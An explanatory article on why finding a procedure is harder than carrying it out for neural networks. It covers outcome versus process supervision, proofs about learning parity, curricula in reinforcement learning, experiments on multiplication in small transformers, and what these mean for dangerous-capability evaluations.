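# When learning a skill is harder than using it, and what that means for testing AI capabilities

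## Finding a procedure and carrying it out

A procedure is a sequence of steps that solves every case of a task, as long multiplication does for any two whole numbers. Finding a procedure is different from carrying it out. Most people can multiply long numbers on paper because a teacher showed them the method, but few would have worked it out if the teacher had only marked their final answers right or wrong. Language models, the artificial intelligence (AI) systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, show a similar difference. This matters because developers and governments test these models for skills that could enable serious harm. A model that fails such a test on its own might pass once someone supplies the method, or it might still fail, and the two cases call for different precautions.

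### How a language model learns

A language model is a neural network, which consists of many simple calculating units joined by connections of varying strength. These strengths are numbers called weights, and they determine how likely the model is to produce each possible output for a given input. Developers train a model by adjusting its weights in two broad stages, pretraining and post-training. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes both stages (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026).

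In pretraining, the model goes through an immense body of text, much of it from the internet, and at each point predicts the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. *Reinforcement Pre-Training* (2025) gives the standard objective as maximizing the sum of log P(x_t | x_0, …, x_{t−1}), where x_t is the token at position t and P is the probability the model assigns to it given the tokens before it. Each adjustment of the weights therefore makes the text people wrote a little more probable. This objective does not single out procedures. If a model learns to multiply during pretraining, it does so because multiplying helps it predict text that contains arithmetic.

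Post-training starts from the pretrained model. Fine-tuning trains an existing model further on a smaller, chosen set of examples. These are often demonstrations, each pairing a question with a good answer, and the model learns to reproduce the answers token by token.

In reinforcement learning, the model samples its own attempts at a task instead of copying a given answer, a scorer rates them, and training makes the highly rated attempts more likely. The ratings may reflect what people prefer. They may also come from a program that compares the final answer with a reference answer or runs the model's code, in which case the reward is often 1 for right and 0 for wrong. In *What Broke & Why*, a practitioner's handbook, Verma (2026) writes that demonstrations teach form, preferences teach taste, and a checking program teaches judgment. "Judgment" slightly overstates what the program teaches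 because, as *The Flexibility Trap* (2026) points out, a program can reward a correct attempt only if the model has already produced one. When every attempt scores zero, the rewards don't favour any attempt over another.

Many current models also write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Each new token depends on the tokens before it, so these steps can hold partial results, much as carried digits do in arithmetic on paper. Writing them out takes more computation each time someone uses the model.

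### Feedback on answers and feedback on steps

*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes outcome supervision, where training feedback covers only the final answer, from process supervision, where it also covers the intermediate steps. The paper classifies fine-tuning on worked solutions as process-based because the model imitates every line of the working, not just the last number.

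The distinction matters because a model can reach a correct answer through faulty work. Suppose a model multiplies 17 by 24 and writes that 17 × 4 is 58 and 17 × 20 is 350. Both products are wrong (they should be 68 and 340), but the errors cancel and the total, 408, is right. Outcome supervision rewards the whole attempt. Process supervision, which *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (2025) describes as a separate reward for each step, would catch both errors. Outcome supervision can also give nine sound steps and one mistake the same zero as gibberish. *Training Large Language Models for Reasoning through Reverse Curriculum Reinforcement Learning* (2024) calls such a signal sparse, meaning that it does little to locate the error.

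Step labels take more work to produce because a person or a formal checker has to judge each step, whereas outcome supervision needs only a reference answer. *The Critical Horizon* (2026) defines an intermediate form of supervision with a label every k steps. Almost every step is labeled when k = 1, and only the outcome is labeled once k reaches the length of the whole attempt.

Because a model samples its attempts, it may fail a problem on one try and solve it on the next. The measure pass@k is the chance that at least one of k sampled attempts succeeds. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, then pass@k equals 1 − (1 − p)^k, so a model that solves a problem one time in ten has a pass@1 of 10% and a pass@5 of about 41%. In practice nobody knows p. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, give the usual estimate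 from N attempts of which C succeed. It is one minus the share of all possible groups of k attempts that contain no success:

pass@k ≈ 1 − (N − C choose k) / (N choose k)

With no successes at all, the estimate is zero for every k, although the true chance may be small and positive.

Researchers disagree about what pass@k implies for further training. *The Flexibility Trap* treats it as, in effect, an upper bound on what reinforcement learning can reach because, it argues, training can only strengthen what the model already samples. Milletarì and Kundu write that it "neither predicts nor bounds" performance after training. They are right by definition, since pass@k describes the model with its current weights and training changes those weights. Progress on easy problems may also bring hard ones within reach. The claim in *The Flexibility Trap* is better read as one about where reinforcement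 learning can start, and experiments are needed to show how far it holds.

### Represent, find, follow

"Can the model do it?" runs together three questions that can have different answers.

One question is whether the network can represent the procedure, that is, whether some setting of its weights would carry the procedure out. This is called expressivity, and it can be settled without any training. *Mind The Gap* (Saldyt and Kambhampati, 2025) uses neural compilation, which translates an algorithm directly into weights. Building a network this way proves that a suitable setting exists. We have to specify what the network is allowed to do, because a network that cannot finish a calculation in one pass may be able to finish it by writing down intermediate steps.

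Learnability is whether training would find a setting of the weights that carries out the procedure. It depends on the training method, the data and the time available, as well as the network. Training adjusts the weights in small steps from their current values, and those steps may not reach a good setting in feasible time, even if one exists. Saldyt and Kambhampati call this shortfall an expressivity–trainability gap. The same network might fail to learn a procedure from outcome supervision, which checks only final answers, but learn it from worked steps. For some tasks, there are proofs about what answers alone can teach.

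The remaining question is whether the trained model can follow the procedure once someone shows it how. Any failure then lies in the execution, because the model already has the method. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) describes a task that isolates this ability by removing the need to devise a plan or recall facts. The prompt contains a dictionary that pairs keys with values. At each turn, the researchers tell the model which keys to look up, and the model must add their values to a running total.

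Being able to implement a procedure, find it, describe it and carry it out are different abilities, and having one does not guarantee the others. A network may be able to implement an algorithm that training never finds, and a trained model may follow written steps that it would not have found on its own. It may also recite a method perfectly but lose its place halfway through carrying it out.

### Ways of showing

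"Showing" covers several kinds of help, which differ in how much of the procedure they supply and in whether they alter the model.

| Kind of help | What it supplies | Does it change the weights? |
|---|---|---|
| Written instructions | The general method, in as much detail as the writer chooses | No |
| Worked examples in the prompt | Solved cases, from which the model has to infer the method | No |
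| Partial solution | Some of the steps for one particular case | Not in a prompt; yes if training starts from it |
| Step-by-step feedback | A verdict on each step that the model tries, but not the step itself | Yes in training; no if it arrives during a conversation |
| Fine-tuning on demonstrations | Many solved cases, usually with the working | Yes |

Help given in the prompt lasts only for that conversation, and it works only if the model can already read and apply it. Fine-tuning changes the weights, so its effects last, but they are harder to interpret. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024) distinguishes between fine-tuning that brings out a skill the model has but does not display when prompted and fine-tuning that teaches a skill it lacked, which can happen in very large training runs. We can't tell which of these happened from a better score alone.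 If a handful of demonstrations is enough to get a model to use an elaborate method, that suggests it already had the skill, since so few examples can hardly teach such a method from scratch. But there is no agreed number of demonstrations at which fine-tuning begins to teach a skill rather than bring it out.

Partial solutions can also form a curriculum, a set of training examples chosen or ordered so that easier cases come before or among hard ones. In a reverse curriculum, the model first starts near the end of a correct solution, where a reward is easy to reach, and later starts further back.

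A model's unaided score is its performance when it must find the method itself, and its aided score is its performance when it is given some or all of the method. An aided score is hard to interpret without a description of what the model was given.

### A six-digit lock

A combination lock with six dials, each numbered 0 to 9, illustrates the difference. Anyone who knows the code can open the lock in six turns, one for each dial. Someone who doesn't know it has a million possible codes to search. If the only feedback is whether the lock opens, a guesser who never repeats a code needs about 500,000 tries on average. This is the barest form of outcome supervision, because each failure rules out only the code just tried.

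Now suppose the lock clicks whenever a dial is in the right place. The guesser can settle the dials one at a time, with at most ten tries for each, so 60 tries are always enough and the average is 33. Only the feedback has changed, and its advantage grows with the length of the code. A seventh dial multiplies the number of possible codes by ten in the silent lock but adds at most ten tries in the clicking one.

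Some kinds of help fall between these extremes. A lock that clicks for each correct pair of dials takes at most 3 × 100 = 300 tries to open, and one that clicks for each correct set of three takes at most 2 × 1,000 = 2,000. A partial solution also shortens the search, since someone who knows the first three digits has 1,000 codes left to try, even if the lock never clicks.

The silent lock also shows how sampling can mislead. A guesser who picks a fresh random code each time has a one-in-a-million chance per try and needs a million tries on average. Its pass@1000 is about 0.1%. An observer who watched a thousand tries would almost certainly see no success, and might conclude that the guesser could not open the lock, even though it could do so in six turns if given the code.

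Real tasks depart from the lock in two ways. A code has no pattern, whereas a model brings a great deal of prior learning to a problem and does not guess uniformly, so the silent-lock figures overstate the difficulty wherever that learning points in the right direction. The lock also makes carrying out the procedure trivial, which long procedures are not. Simon (1962), in *The Architecture of Complexity*, imagined two watchmakers, Tempus and Hora, who both know how to build a watch of about 1,000 parts. Each has a 1% chance of an interruption while adding any one part. Tempus's unfinished watch falls to pieces at every interruption, and he completes one in only about 44 of every million attempts. Hora builds stable subassemblies of ten and loses only the one in hand. Simon put Hora's advantage at about four thousand to one. (His shortcut undercounts Hora's own labour, and a fuller calculation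 gives about two thousand.)

A model that has flawless instructions but a 1% chance of an uncorrected error at each step will almost certainly fail a thousand-step task. It is in the same position as Tempus, the watchmaker in Herbert Simon's parable whose unfinished watches fell apart whenever he was interrupted. Checking and saving partial results might let the model finish.

### Testing for dangerous capabilities

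A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model could enable serious harm, such as by helping an amateur make a biological weapon. Evaluators use stand-ins because the real task is often unethical or too costly to run. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, lists multiple-choice questions, practical tasks for a model with tools, open-ended questions that people grade, and trials of how much a model helps human participants.

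Elicitation means using prompting, tools, fine-tuning or scaffolding (software around the model that helps it plan and act) to get the best performance a model can give. The Google DeepMind paper sets the target at roughly the effort a motivated bad actor would make. It also concedes that further improvement is always possible, so there is no clear stopping point.

Giving the model a method is one such improvement, and an evaluation that leaves it out may score the model below what it could do with a knowledgeable helper. Evaluations can also score a model too high. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evaluation gap", in which results from tests before release do not reliably predict a system's usefulness or risk in the world and often seem to overstate how well it performs in practice. A model that does well on short, tidy test questions may still fail partway through a long procedure, even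 if someone has explained it carefully. The question is therefore whether dangerous-capability evaluations overestimate or underestimate what a model could do once someone shows it how, and by how much.

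## What has been proved about learning from answers alone

The clearest proofs concern a puzzle called subset parity. Someone secretly picks k positions out of d. Each example is a string of d random values, each +1 or −1, along with an answer, which is the product of the values in the secret positions. The learner sees many examples and then has to predict the answers for new strings. If d = 5 and the secret positions are 1, 2 and 4, the string (+1, −1, −1, −1, +1) has the answer (+1)(−1)(−1) = +1.

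The gap between finding a procedure and carrying it out is about as wide in parity as in any task. With d = 64 and k = 32, someone who knows the positions needs 31 multiplications, while someone who doesn't has about 1.8 × 10^18 possible subsets to consider. A guess with 31 positions right and one wrong predicts the answer no better than chance, so the learner can't tell when it is getting close.

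Suppose each example also shows the intermediate products. We can multiply the 32 secret values in pairs to get 16 products, multiply those in pairs to get eight, and so on down to the answer, which makes 31 labels. These labels help in the same way as the clicks of the combination lock. The first label is the product of two of the 64 inputs, so only 2,016 pairs could have produced it. A wrong pair agrees with the label half the time, so each example rules out about half of the remaining wrong pairs, and 20 examples will almost always leave only the right one. Later labels have somewhat more candidate pairs, because earlier products can now be factors too, but the total number of candidate pairs for all 31 labels is still below 100,000.

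### Why the gradient carries so little information

A neural network does not test subsets one by one. Training computes a gradient, which gives the effect of a small change in each weight on the average error, and then moves all the weights a little in the direction that reduces the error. Let f be the network's output, y the correct answer and ∇f the response of the output to each weight. If the error is half the average of (y − f)², its gradient is

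average of f∇f − average of y∇f

Only the second term involves the secret subset. The network can therefore learn about the subset only through the correlation between y and ∇f.

That correlation is tiny because any two different parities are uncorrelated. Multiplying them together cancels the positions they share, since (+1)² and (−1)² are both 1, and leaves the product of the positions that belong to just one of them. That product is +1 as often as −1. Uncorrelated functions behave like directions at right angles, so if F² is the average squared size of ∇f, its squared correlations with all the parities add up to at most F². With N possible subsets, they average at most F²/N. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues proved this bound in 2017, and the later results on parity build on it.

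With N = 1.8 × 10^18 and F = 1, the part of the gradient that depends on the secret subset is typically smaller than one billionth. The rest of the gradient is the same whichever subset is right. For comparison, ordinary 32-bit arithmetic rounds numbers at about one part in ten million. If the label depends on one of only 2,016 pairs, the same bound is about 0.02, which is large enough to allow a usable signal.

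### Learning with and without the intermediate products

In *Sub-Task Decomposition Enables Learning in Sequence to Sequence Tasks*, Wies, Levine and Shashua (2022) prove two results about learning parities over half of the positions. The first is for a recurrent neural network, which reads its input one item at a time and carries a running state. If training includes the intermediate products, the network can reach any desired error rate with a number of weight updates that grows only polynomially with d (like d² or d³). The second result is that when training includes only the answers, the error rate almost always stays near 50% unless the number of updates grows exponentially with d.

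Their network is trained with teacher forcing, which means it is given the correct earlier products even where its own would have been wrong. In the test, it has to build on its own products, so an early mistake can make the later ones wrong too. Wies and colleagues show that the chance of a wrong final answer is at most the sum of the chances of error at each step. With 31 steps and a 0.1% chance of error at each, the chance of a wrong final answer is at most 3.1%.

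They also ran the comparison on a transformer, the kind of network behind current language models. It was the size of BERT-base, a Google model from 2018. On 32-bit strings, where there are about 600 million possible subsets, the transformer had learned nothing from answers alone after more than two million training steps, but it learned the task easily with the intermediate products.

Kim and Suzuki (2024), in *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought*, prove that a one-layer transformer can learn parity in a single weight update with teacher forcing, given somewhat more than d² examples. The network computes each new value from a mix of earlier positions, weighted by attention. Kim and Suzuki build in the multiplication, so training only has to adjust the attention weights to select the right values to multiply. These weights start out equal, and the gradient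 for each label then contains, for every pair of positions, the average of the label times the two values. For the right pair this average is exactly 1, because the label is the product of those two values. For a wrong pair it is typically about 1/√n with n examples, or about 0.003 with 100,000 examples. Because of this difference, one large update can shift the attention to the right pairs for all the labels at once.

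They also prove a result without teacher forcing, where the network generates the whole chain of products during training, working from its own earlier steps instead of the correct ones. Training takes log₂ k updates, one for each level of the tree of products, or five for k = 32. A filter blocks the later levels until the earlier ones produce something informative. This is still process supervision, because the training error compares every intermediate product with its true value.

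Their simulations with d = 64 and k = 32 used 100,000 examples. Training on answers alone failed completely, and the network's output settled near zero. Training on the intermediate products succeeded only with teacher forcing or the filter. With neither, the network reduced its error on some intermediate products, but its final answers never got better than guessing.

The order of the steps also affects how many examples are needed. *Learning to Think from Multiple Thinkers* (2026) reports experiments on strings of 100 bits in which the secret subset had up to 90 positions. When every example worked through the positions in the same order, the number of examples the transformer needed hardly depended on k. When the order varied from example to example, the number rose roughly in proportion to k, though learning remained feasible.

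*Transformers Provably Learn to Internalize Chain-of-Thought* (2026) proves that a transformer with log₂ k layers that learns parity from written steps can absorb those steps in stages until it gives the answer directly. The network can therefore compute parity in one pass, so its failure to learn parity from answers alone is a problem of learnability rather than expressivity.

### What the barrier depends on

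The answers contain enough information to identify the subset. If we write 0 for +1 and 1 for −1, the product becomes a sum, and the answer depends only on whether that sum is even or odd. Each position has one unknown, which is 1 if the position belongs to the subset and 0 if it doesn't, so each example gives one linear equation in 64 unknowns. A few more than 64 random examples are usually enough to determine all the unknowns. Gaussian elimination, the schoolbook method for solving simultaneous equations, then finds them in on the order of 64³ ≈ 262,000 operations.

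The barrier therefore comes from the training method. Gaussian elimination combines individual examples, whereas the lower bounds apply to a learner that processes each example separately and receives only the averaged gradient. Wies and colleagues note that their negative result covers full gradient descent, which averages over all the data, but not stochastic gradient descent, which uses one example or a small batch at a time. Abbe and Sandon proved in 2020 that the stochastic version can learn parities efficiently from a specially designed set of initial weights. Developers don't start from such weights, but the proof rules out a general claim that neural networks can't learn parity from answers.

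The lower bounds also assume that small errors disturb the gradient in the most damaging way possible. Kim and Suzuki point out that the negative theorem in the earlier paper holds only for certain adversarial disturbances. Rounding errors in a real computer are not adversarial, so the proofs don't strictly cover ordinary training. The evidence that ordinary training also fails comes from the experiments.

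The proof is also weaker when the number of examples is limited. Two parities that are uncorrelated over all possible strings will look slightly correlated in a sample of n strings, by about 1/√n, which gives the gradient a little more information. Kim and Suzuki's exponential bound requires exponentially many examples. Their direct comparison with the one-update result needs more than d^11 examples and shows only that a modest polynomial number of updates is not enough. At d = 64, d^11 is about 7 × 10^19, which exceeds the number of subsets of 64 bits. The theorem describes how the difficulty grows with d but gives no practical guarantee for 64 bits.

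Intermediate steps still seem to help when the answer depends on every bit and there is no subset to find. *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers* (2026) derives a much better learning guarantee for this full parity with a chain of thought than without one. This result is less decisive than the lower bounds for a hidden subset, because a weak guarantee doesn't prove that learning fails.

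### Easy cases in reinforcement learning

*Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) proves that reinforcement learning that rewards only the final answer can teach a step-by-step procedure if the training data include enough easy cases.

Their task is called chain identification. The prompt describes two separate chains of n points each by listing their links in jumbled order, and gives a starting point. The model must name the last point of the chain that contains the starting point. It may write other points first, and the attempt ends when it names the last point of either chain. The reward is 1 for the correct last point and 0 for the other. A simple procedure solves every case: find the link that leads on from the current point, write down the next point and repeat.

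Under a standard assumption in complexity theory, no transformer with a fixed number of layers can solve all cases in a single step, but one layer is enough if the model writes out intermediate steps. The reward does not require the efficient procedure, so a model that moves back and forth along the right chain for a long time before reaching its end can also score almost perfectly.

Ran-Milo and colleagues use simplicity mass to measure the share of easy cases in a training set. The s-simplicity mass is the share of cases that start within s steps of the end. For example, if one case in five starts within three steps of the end, the 3-simplicity mass is 0.2.

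If, for a fixed s, this mass is a constant c > 0 regardless of chain length, then training makes each step a correct forward step with probability at least 1 − ε, in time that grows no faster than n²/(cε²). This holds from any starting point, including ones farther from the end than any in training. Traversing a long chain takes many correct steps in a row, so ε must shrink roughly as 1/n for the whole traversal to be reliable. That raises the time bound to about n⁴, which is still polynomial. The proof also requires a gap in the training data between easy and hard cases. The researchers think this condition comes from their method of proof, and training succeeded without it in their experiments.

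If every case starts at least some fixed fraction of n away from the end, the model's behaviour barely changes unless training lasts for a time exponential in n.

The reason is that an untrained model sometimes makes a long stray jump, after which it is equally likely to finish at either end, so the reward no longer depends on how good the earlier steps were. As a simplified illustration, suppose the model avoids such jumps with probability 70% at each step and finds the right end whenever it avoids them all. It then answers correctly about 67% of the time when it starts three steps from the end, and about 50.001% of the time when it starts 30 steps away. The model is rewarded often in both cases, unlike in training where every attempt scores zero, but from 30 steps away the rewards give almost no information about which steps to repeat. Short cases do provide that information, and because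 a forward step is the same operation everywhere, what the model learns on them also works on long ones.

This theorem applies to a very simple transformer that already has some relevant skill. Before training, the transformer must be more likely to step forward than backward by a fixed margin. Training turns this slight tendency into a reliable procedure, so the theorem does not show that rewards can create a skill from nothing.

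The researchers also trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small general-purpose language model, to solve systems of arithmetic equations, with a reward that did not score the working. Accuracy on problems of difficulty 15 was 52.9% after training only on that difficulty, 96.2% after training on an even mix of difficulties 1 to 15, and 91.6% after training on a mix that stopped at 10. Training only on very simple problems failed. Including easier problems helped a lot, which agrees with the theory, but the 52.9% score does not show that the model learned nothing from hard problems.

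### What a curriculum has to contain

Bu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Sample Efficiency of Curriculum Post-Training for Transformer Reasoning*, calculate how much a curriculum can save. They treat reasoning as a path down a tree. At each step, the starting model chooses among about d options with equal probability, and the correct path has k steps followed by a decision to stop. A sampled attempt follows that path with probability about 1/d^(k+1).

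In this setting, ignoring logarithmic factors, direct training on the full task needs at least about d^(2k+2) samples, while a curriculum needs at most about (k + 1)d². In parity, an attempt that goes wrong still gets the right answer half the time, so choosing the right first position raises the success rate above one half by only about 1/d^k or less. The exponents double because detecting a bias of size g in a coin takes about 1/g² tosses. With a curriculum, the difference at each stage is about 1/d, which d² samples can detect.

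For d = 64 and k = 3, the formulas give about 3 × 10^14 samples without a curriculum and about 16,000 with one. Bu and colleagues simulated a smaller case, with d = 8 and k = 3. Both of their curricula reached the solution with 76 samples, whereas direct training needed about 1.6 million.

One of these curricula starts with short paths and lengthens them, and the other, a reverse curriculum, gradually withdraws hints. Both require someone who already knows the correct path. In parity, rewarding the model for the answer to a shorter path amounts to labelling an intermediate product, so the first curriculum is a form of process supervision delivered in stages. The easy cases in chain identification are different because they are ordinary problems with ordinary answers, so nobody has to break up a hard problem to produce them. The comparison between direct training and the curricula is also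 somewhat uneven, because in the theorem direct training gets one weight update and the curricula get k + 1.

*RL for Reasoning by Adaptively Revealing Rationales* (2025) gives a similar argument for a chain of parities, most of which involve three bits. Without guidance, the chance of getting the whole chain right shrinks exponentially with its length. Revealing part of the solution supplies one of the three bits, leaving a two-bit parity that takes far fewer examples to learn.

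### When answers are nearly as good as steps

In *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, Jia, Rakhlin and Xie seem to reach the opposite conclusion. They prove that outcome supervision needs at most polynomially more data than process supervision, provided the data cover the relevant situations well enough.

Their learner starts with a fixed collection of attempts, each with a total reward. It finds a set of step rewards whose sums match these totals as closely as possible, and then trains as if someone had supplied the step rewards. For attempts of H steps, the number of examples needed to estimate a strategy's total reward to within an error e grows roughly as

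H³ × C × log(number of candidate reward functions) / e²

The coverage coefficient C compares the strategy under evaluation with the one that produced the data. It is the largest ratio of how often the first strategy takes a particular action in a particular situation to how often the second does. C is large if the strategy under evaluation often does something that the data almost never contain.

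A multiple-choice test shows when this works. Suppose a test has six questions with ten options each, and a learner sees many randomly completed answer sheets with their total marks. Choosing the right option for question 4 raises the average total by one mark, whatever the answers to the other questions, so the learner can work out the answer key without seeing the marks for each question. A random answer is right one time in ten, so C is 10.

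If the grader instead reports only whether all six answers are right, the marks for single questions no longer add up to the reported result, so the theorem can't recover them. To fit this all-or-nothing test into the same framework, the description of each situation must include all the earlier answers. A random sheet is fully correct one time in a million, so C becomes 1,000,000.

Language models are closer to the second case. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie acknowledge in their discussion of a common training method that the situation at each token includes all the text before it. Covering every step then means covering whole attempts, and C can grow exponentially with their length. The theorem still holds when C is that large, but it no longer guarantees that learning is feasible.

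Their result also concerns the number of examples needed, not the amount of computation. In parity, for example, a few dozen answers are enough to identify the subset, but gradient training can't use them to find it. The two sets of results are therefore consistent. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie suggest that any gap seen in practice probably comes from the algorithms rather than from too little information in the answers.

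*Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2025) extends the analysis to learners that collect their own data. With good coverage, a learner again needs only modestly more attempts with outcome rewards than with step rewards. But the paper also shows that the gap can be large even when the task is short. It constructs a class of problems with just two steps and a reward function with d parameters. A learner given step rewards needs about d²/ε² attempts to come within ε of the best possible performance, while any learner given only the total reward needs a number of attempts exponential in d.

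In favourable conditions, training on outcomes can even improve a model's ability to check individual steps. In *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning*, Fan, Cong and colleagues (2026) trained a small Qwen model to judge worked solutions, rewarding it only for correctly judging whether the whole solution was right. After training on 3,200 solutions, its score for locating the first error on a mathematics benchmark rose from 60.3 to 85.2 out of 100. They attribute this to the close link between steps and outcomes in mathematics, where the validity of the steps largely determines whether the answer is right. The model could also already do a fair amount of checking before training.

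### Functions with a secret key

Gaussian elimination gets around the barrier for parity, but if standard assumptions hold, no efficient method can do the same for some cryptographic functions. In 1986 Goldreich, Goldwasser and Micali showed how to build pseudorandom functions, each of which depends on a secret key. Anyone with the key can compute the outputs quickly. Without it, no efficient method can tell the outputs from coin tosses, however many input-output pairs it collects in feasible time. A 128-bit key has about 3.4 × 10^38 possible values, and if the function is secure, no known method finds the right one much faster than trying them one by one.

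Wies and colleagues use such functions to generalise their parity result. Any efficiently computable function can be broken into simple logic gates, each of which depends on only a few earlier values. If the training data include the output of every gate, a neural network can learn the function with polynomially many examples and updates. If the data include only inputs and final outputs, then for some of these functions no polynomial-time learner can beat guessing by a fixed margin, whether or not it uses averaged gradients.

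Nobody has proved the underlying assumptions, and doing so would settle whether P equals NP. The theorem shows that an extreme gap can exist, but not that such gaps are common, because ciphers are designed to defeat learners and most tasks are not. It is also unclear how much help a learner needs to close such a gap. The proof uses a label for every gate, and Wies and colleagues leave open whether a small, fixed number of intermediate labels would give a similar advantage for parity. But for a function with a key, the missing information can be very short. A system that can already follow the published algorithm needs only the key, and a 128-bit key is 32 hexadecimal characters.

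## Small networks that can hold an algorithm but do not learn it

Small transformers often fail to learn long multiplication from answers, even though it involves no secret key. In *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025) trained the same network in two ways to multiply four-digit numbers. The network had two layers, each with four attention heads, which are units that select which earlier positions to read from. Its weights started out random, so it had not been trained on any arithmetic beforehand. The training set had 80,800 problems, with all numbers written units first.

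When training supplied only the answers, the network got at most about 1% of products exactly right. About 81% of its individual digits were correct, and neither figure had improved after 60 passes through the data. It did just as badly on the problems it had trained on, so it had not memorized them. A network with 12 layers and eight heads did no better.

*From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT* (Deng, Choi and Shieber, 2024) introduced the other training method, stepwise internalization. The network first learns to write out its working before the answer. For 8331 × 5015, the working lists the partial products 41,655, 83,310, 0 and 41,655,000, along with running totals. Training then deletes the first eight tokens of the working, and eight more after each further pass through the data, until only the question and the answer remain. After 13 passes, the network answered all 1,000 test problems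 correctly without writing any steps.

Two layers are therefore enough to multiply four-digit numbers, and the failed network could have represented a solution that its training did not find. But the two networks ended up with different weights, so the success of one does not show that the other had a hidden skill. Nor could anyone have tested whether the failed network would follow instructions, because it had seen only multiplication problems and couldn't read instructions. The experiment tests what training finds, so it leaves open what a trained model could do once someone explained the method.

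### Why the middle digits stall

If we number the digits from the right, starting at 0, and call them a_i in one number and b_j in the other, each digit of the product comes from a column total:

t_k = (sum of a_i × b_j over all pairs with i + j = k) + carry from column k − 1

The total t_k is the sum of the products in column k plus the carry from the previous column. Its last digit is digit k of the answer, and the rest carries over to the next column. In 8331 × 5015, column 3 contains 8 × 5, 3 × 1, 3 × 0 and 1 × 5, which add up to 48. A carry of 1 makes 49, so digit 3 of the answer is 9 and 4 carries over. The eight column totals, starting from the units, are 5, 16, 19, 49, 27, 17, 41 and 4, which give 41,779,965. The units digit depends on a single product, whereas digit 3 depends on ten, four in its own column and six that affect it through carries.

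The network trained on answers soon learned the two lowest digits and the highest digit, which depends mostly on the leading digits of the two numbers. It learned digit 2 later and never learned digits 3 to 6. All the remaining error came from these middle digits, and it had stopped falling. Bai and colleagues conclude that the network was stuck in a local optimum, where small changes to the weights no longer help even though very different weights would solve the task.

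A rough calculation suggests why training might get stuck. Suppose the digits are random and a network computes a column correctly but leaves out one product. It then gets the digit right only if the missing product ends in 0, which happens 27% of the time. With two products missing, it is right 14.5% of the time, compared with 10% for blind guessing. Getting part of the column right therefore improves accuracy only a little, much as finding a nearly correct subset in parity doesn't improve it at all.

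### How the successful network multiplies

Bai and colleagues changed one input digit at a time and measured the effect on each digit of the answer. In the successful network, the input digits affected the answer digits they should. In the failed network, some of the effects on the middle digits were missing. The researchers could also estimate the column totals from the successful network's internal state with a linear formula. The same method gave much larger errors in the failed network.

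The successful network stores the products of digit pairs and retrieves them later. In the first layer, each head attends to one digit from each number and writes a blend of the two at the current position, which identifies the pair and therefore its product. When the network produces an answer digit, the second layer attends to the few earlier positions that hold the pairs that digit depends on.

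Digit 2 of 8331 × 5015 depends on the products 3 × 5, 3 × 1 and 1 × 0, plus a carry. The first layer stores the digit pair for 3 × 5 at the units digit of 5015, and the pairs for the other two products at the hundreds digit. It stores two other pairs, which the carry depends on, at the position of the first answer digit.

If the failed network lacks the column totals, training it to produce them should fix the problem. Bai and colleagues attached a linear readout to two heads in the second layer and added its error to the usual one:

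training error = error on the answer + λ × average of (predicted t_k − true t_k)²

Here λ sets the weight of the extra term. With this term added, the two-layer network reached 99% accuracy without training on written working. It still learned the outer digits first and digit 5 last.

This is still process supervision, even though there was no chain of thought to imitate, because each training problem came with eight correct intermediate values. Whoever supplies these values must already know how to multiply. But they are compact compared with the written working, which takes about 46 tokens for a problem of this size in the version by Deng and colleagues.

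### How much the failure depends on the set-up

Deng and colleagues started from GPT-2 Small, a 12-layer language model that OpenAI had already trained on text, and used ten times as many multiplication problems. Training on answers alone gave 29% accuracy on four-digit numbers, 1% on five-digit numbers and 0% on seven- and nine-digit numbers. Stepwise internalization gave 100%, 95%, 95% and 99% on the same four lengths. They also list scores for MathGLM, a family of models built for arithmetic. The largest, with two billion weights, reached 95% on four-digit numbers without written steps.

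Stepwise internalization is delicate and has limits. Each deletion changes the task abruptly, so Deng and colleagues reset the optimizer, the part of the training program that uses past gradients to set the size of each update. They also occasionally deleted a few extra tokens early to prepare the model for the next stage. With 11-digit numbers, GPT-2 Small's accuracy stayed above 70% when some of the intermediate steps remained, but fell to zero when all were removed. Parity allows larger deletions, and *Transformers Provably Learn to Internalize Chain-of-Thought* removes a whole level of the tree of products at each stage.

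Even the spacing of the digits can affect learning. Satariyan, Cousin and Biau (2026), in *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable*, trained a six-layer transformer on a million four-digit problems with answers only. It scored 1% when the digits ran together and 89% when a space separated them. Two more runs with spaces scored 80% and 78%. A transformer predicts each token from the position before it. They suggest that without spaces, the same position has to represent one digit and work out the next, while a space leaves a position free for the calculation.

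The network with spaces did learn to carry. Satariyan and colleagues replaced its internal state at the space before digit 3 with the state from another problem with a different carry. In up to 84% of cases, the digit changed to match the new carry. The state they swapped in might hold the whole column total instead of just the carry, but either would be an intermediate result that nobody had supplied. The comparison of formats is less certain because they ran the version without spaces only once and did not test their explanation.

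Written steps do not guarantee success, because each step has to be small enough for the network to do in one go. In *Algorithmic Scratchpads and Curriculum Staging for Arithmetic Reasoning in Tiny Transformers* (2026), a six-layer network learned to split a problem such as 983 × 43 into simple products. It usually got the products right but scored 0% on multi-digit multiplication, because the last line required it to add as many as nine numbers at once.

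| Network | What training supplied | Exact answers, 4 × 4 digits |
|---|---|---|
| Two layers (Bai and colleagues) | Answers | About 1% or less |
| 12 layers (Bai and colleagues) | Answers | About 1% or less |
| Two layers (Bai and colleagues) | Written steps, gradually removed | 100% |
| Two layers (Bai and colleagues) | Answers and column totals | 99% |
| GPT-2 Small (Deng and colleagues) | Answers | 29% |
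| GPT-2 Small (Deng and colleagues) | Written steps, gradually removed | 100% |
| Six layers (Satariyan and colleagues) | Answers, digits run together | 1% |
| Six layers (Satariyan and colleagues) | Answers, digits spaced out | 78–89% |

The networks also differ in size, prior training and amount of data, so only rows from the same source are directly comparable. Across all the rows, networks can learn four-digit multiplication from answers alone in some set-ups. Supplying the steps made success much less dependent on the set-up.

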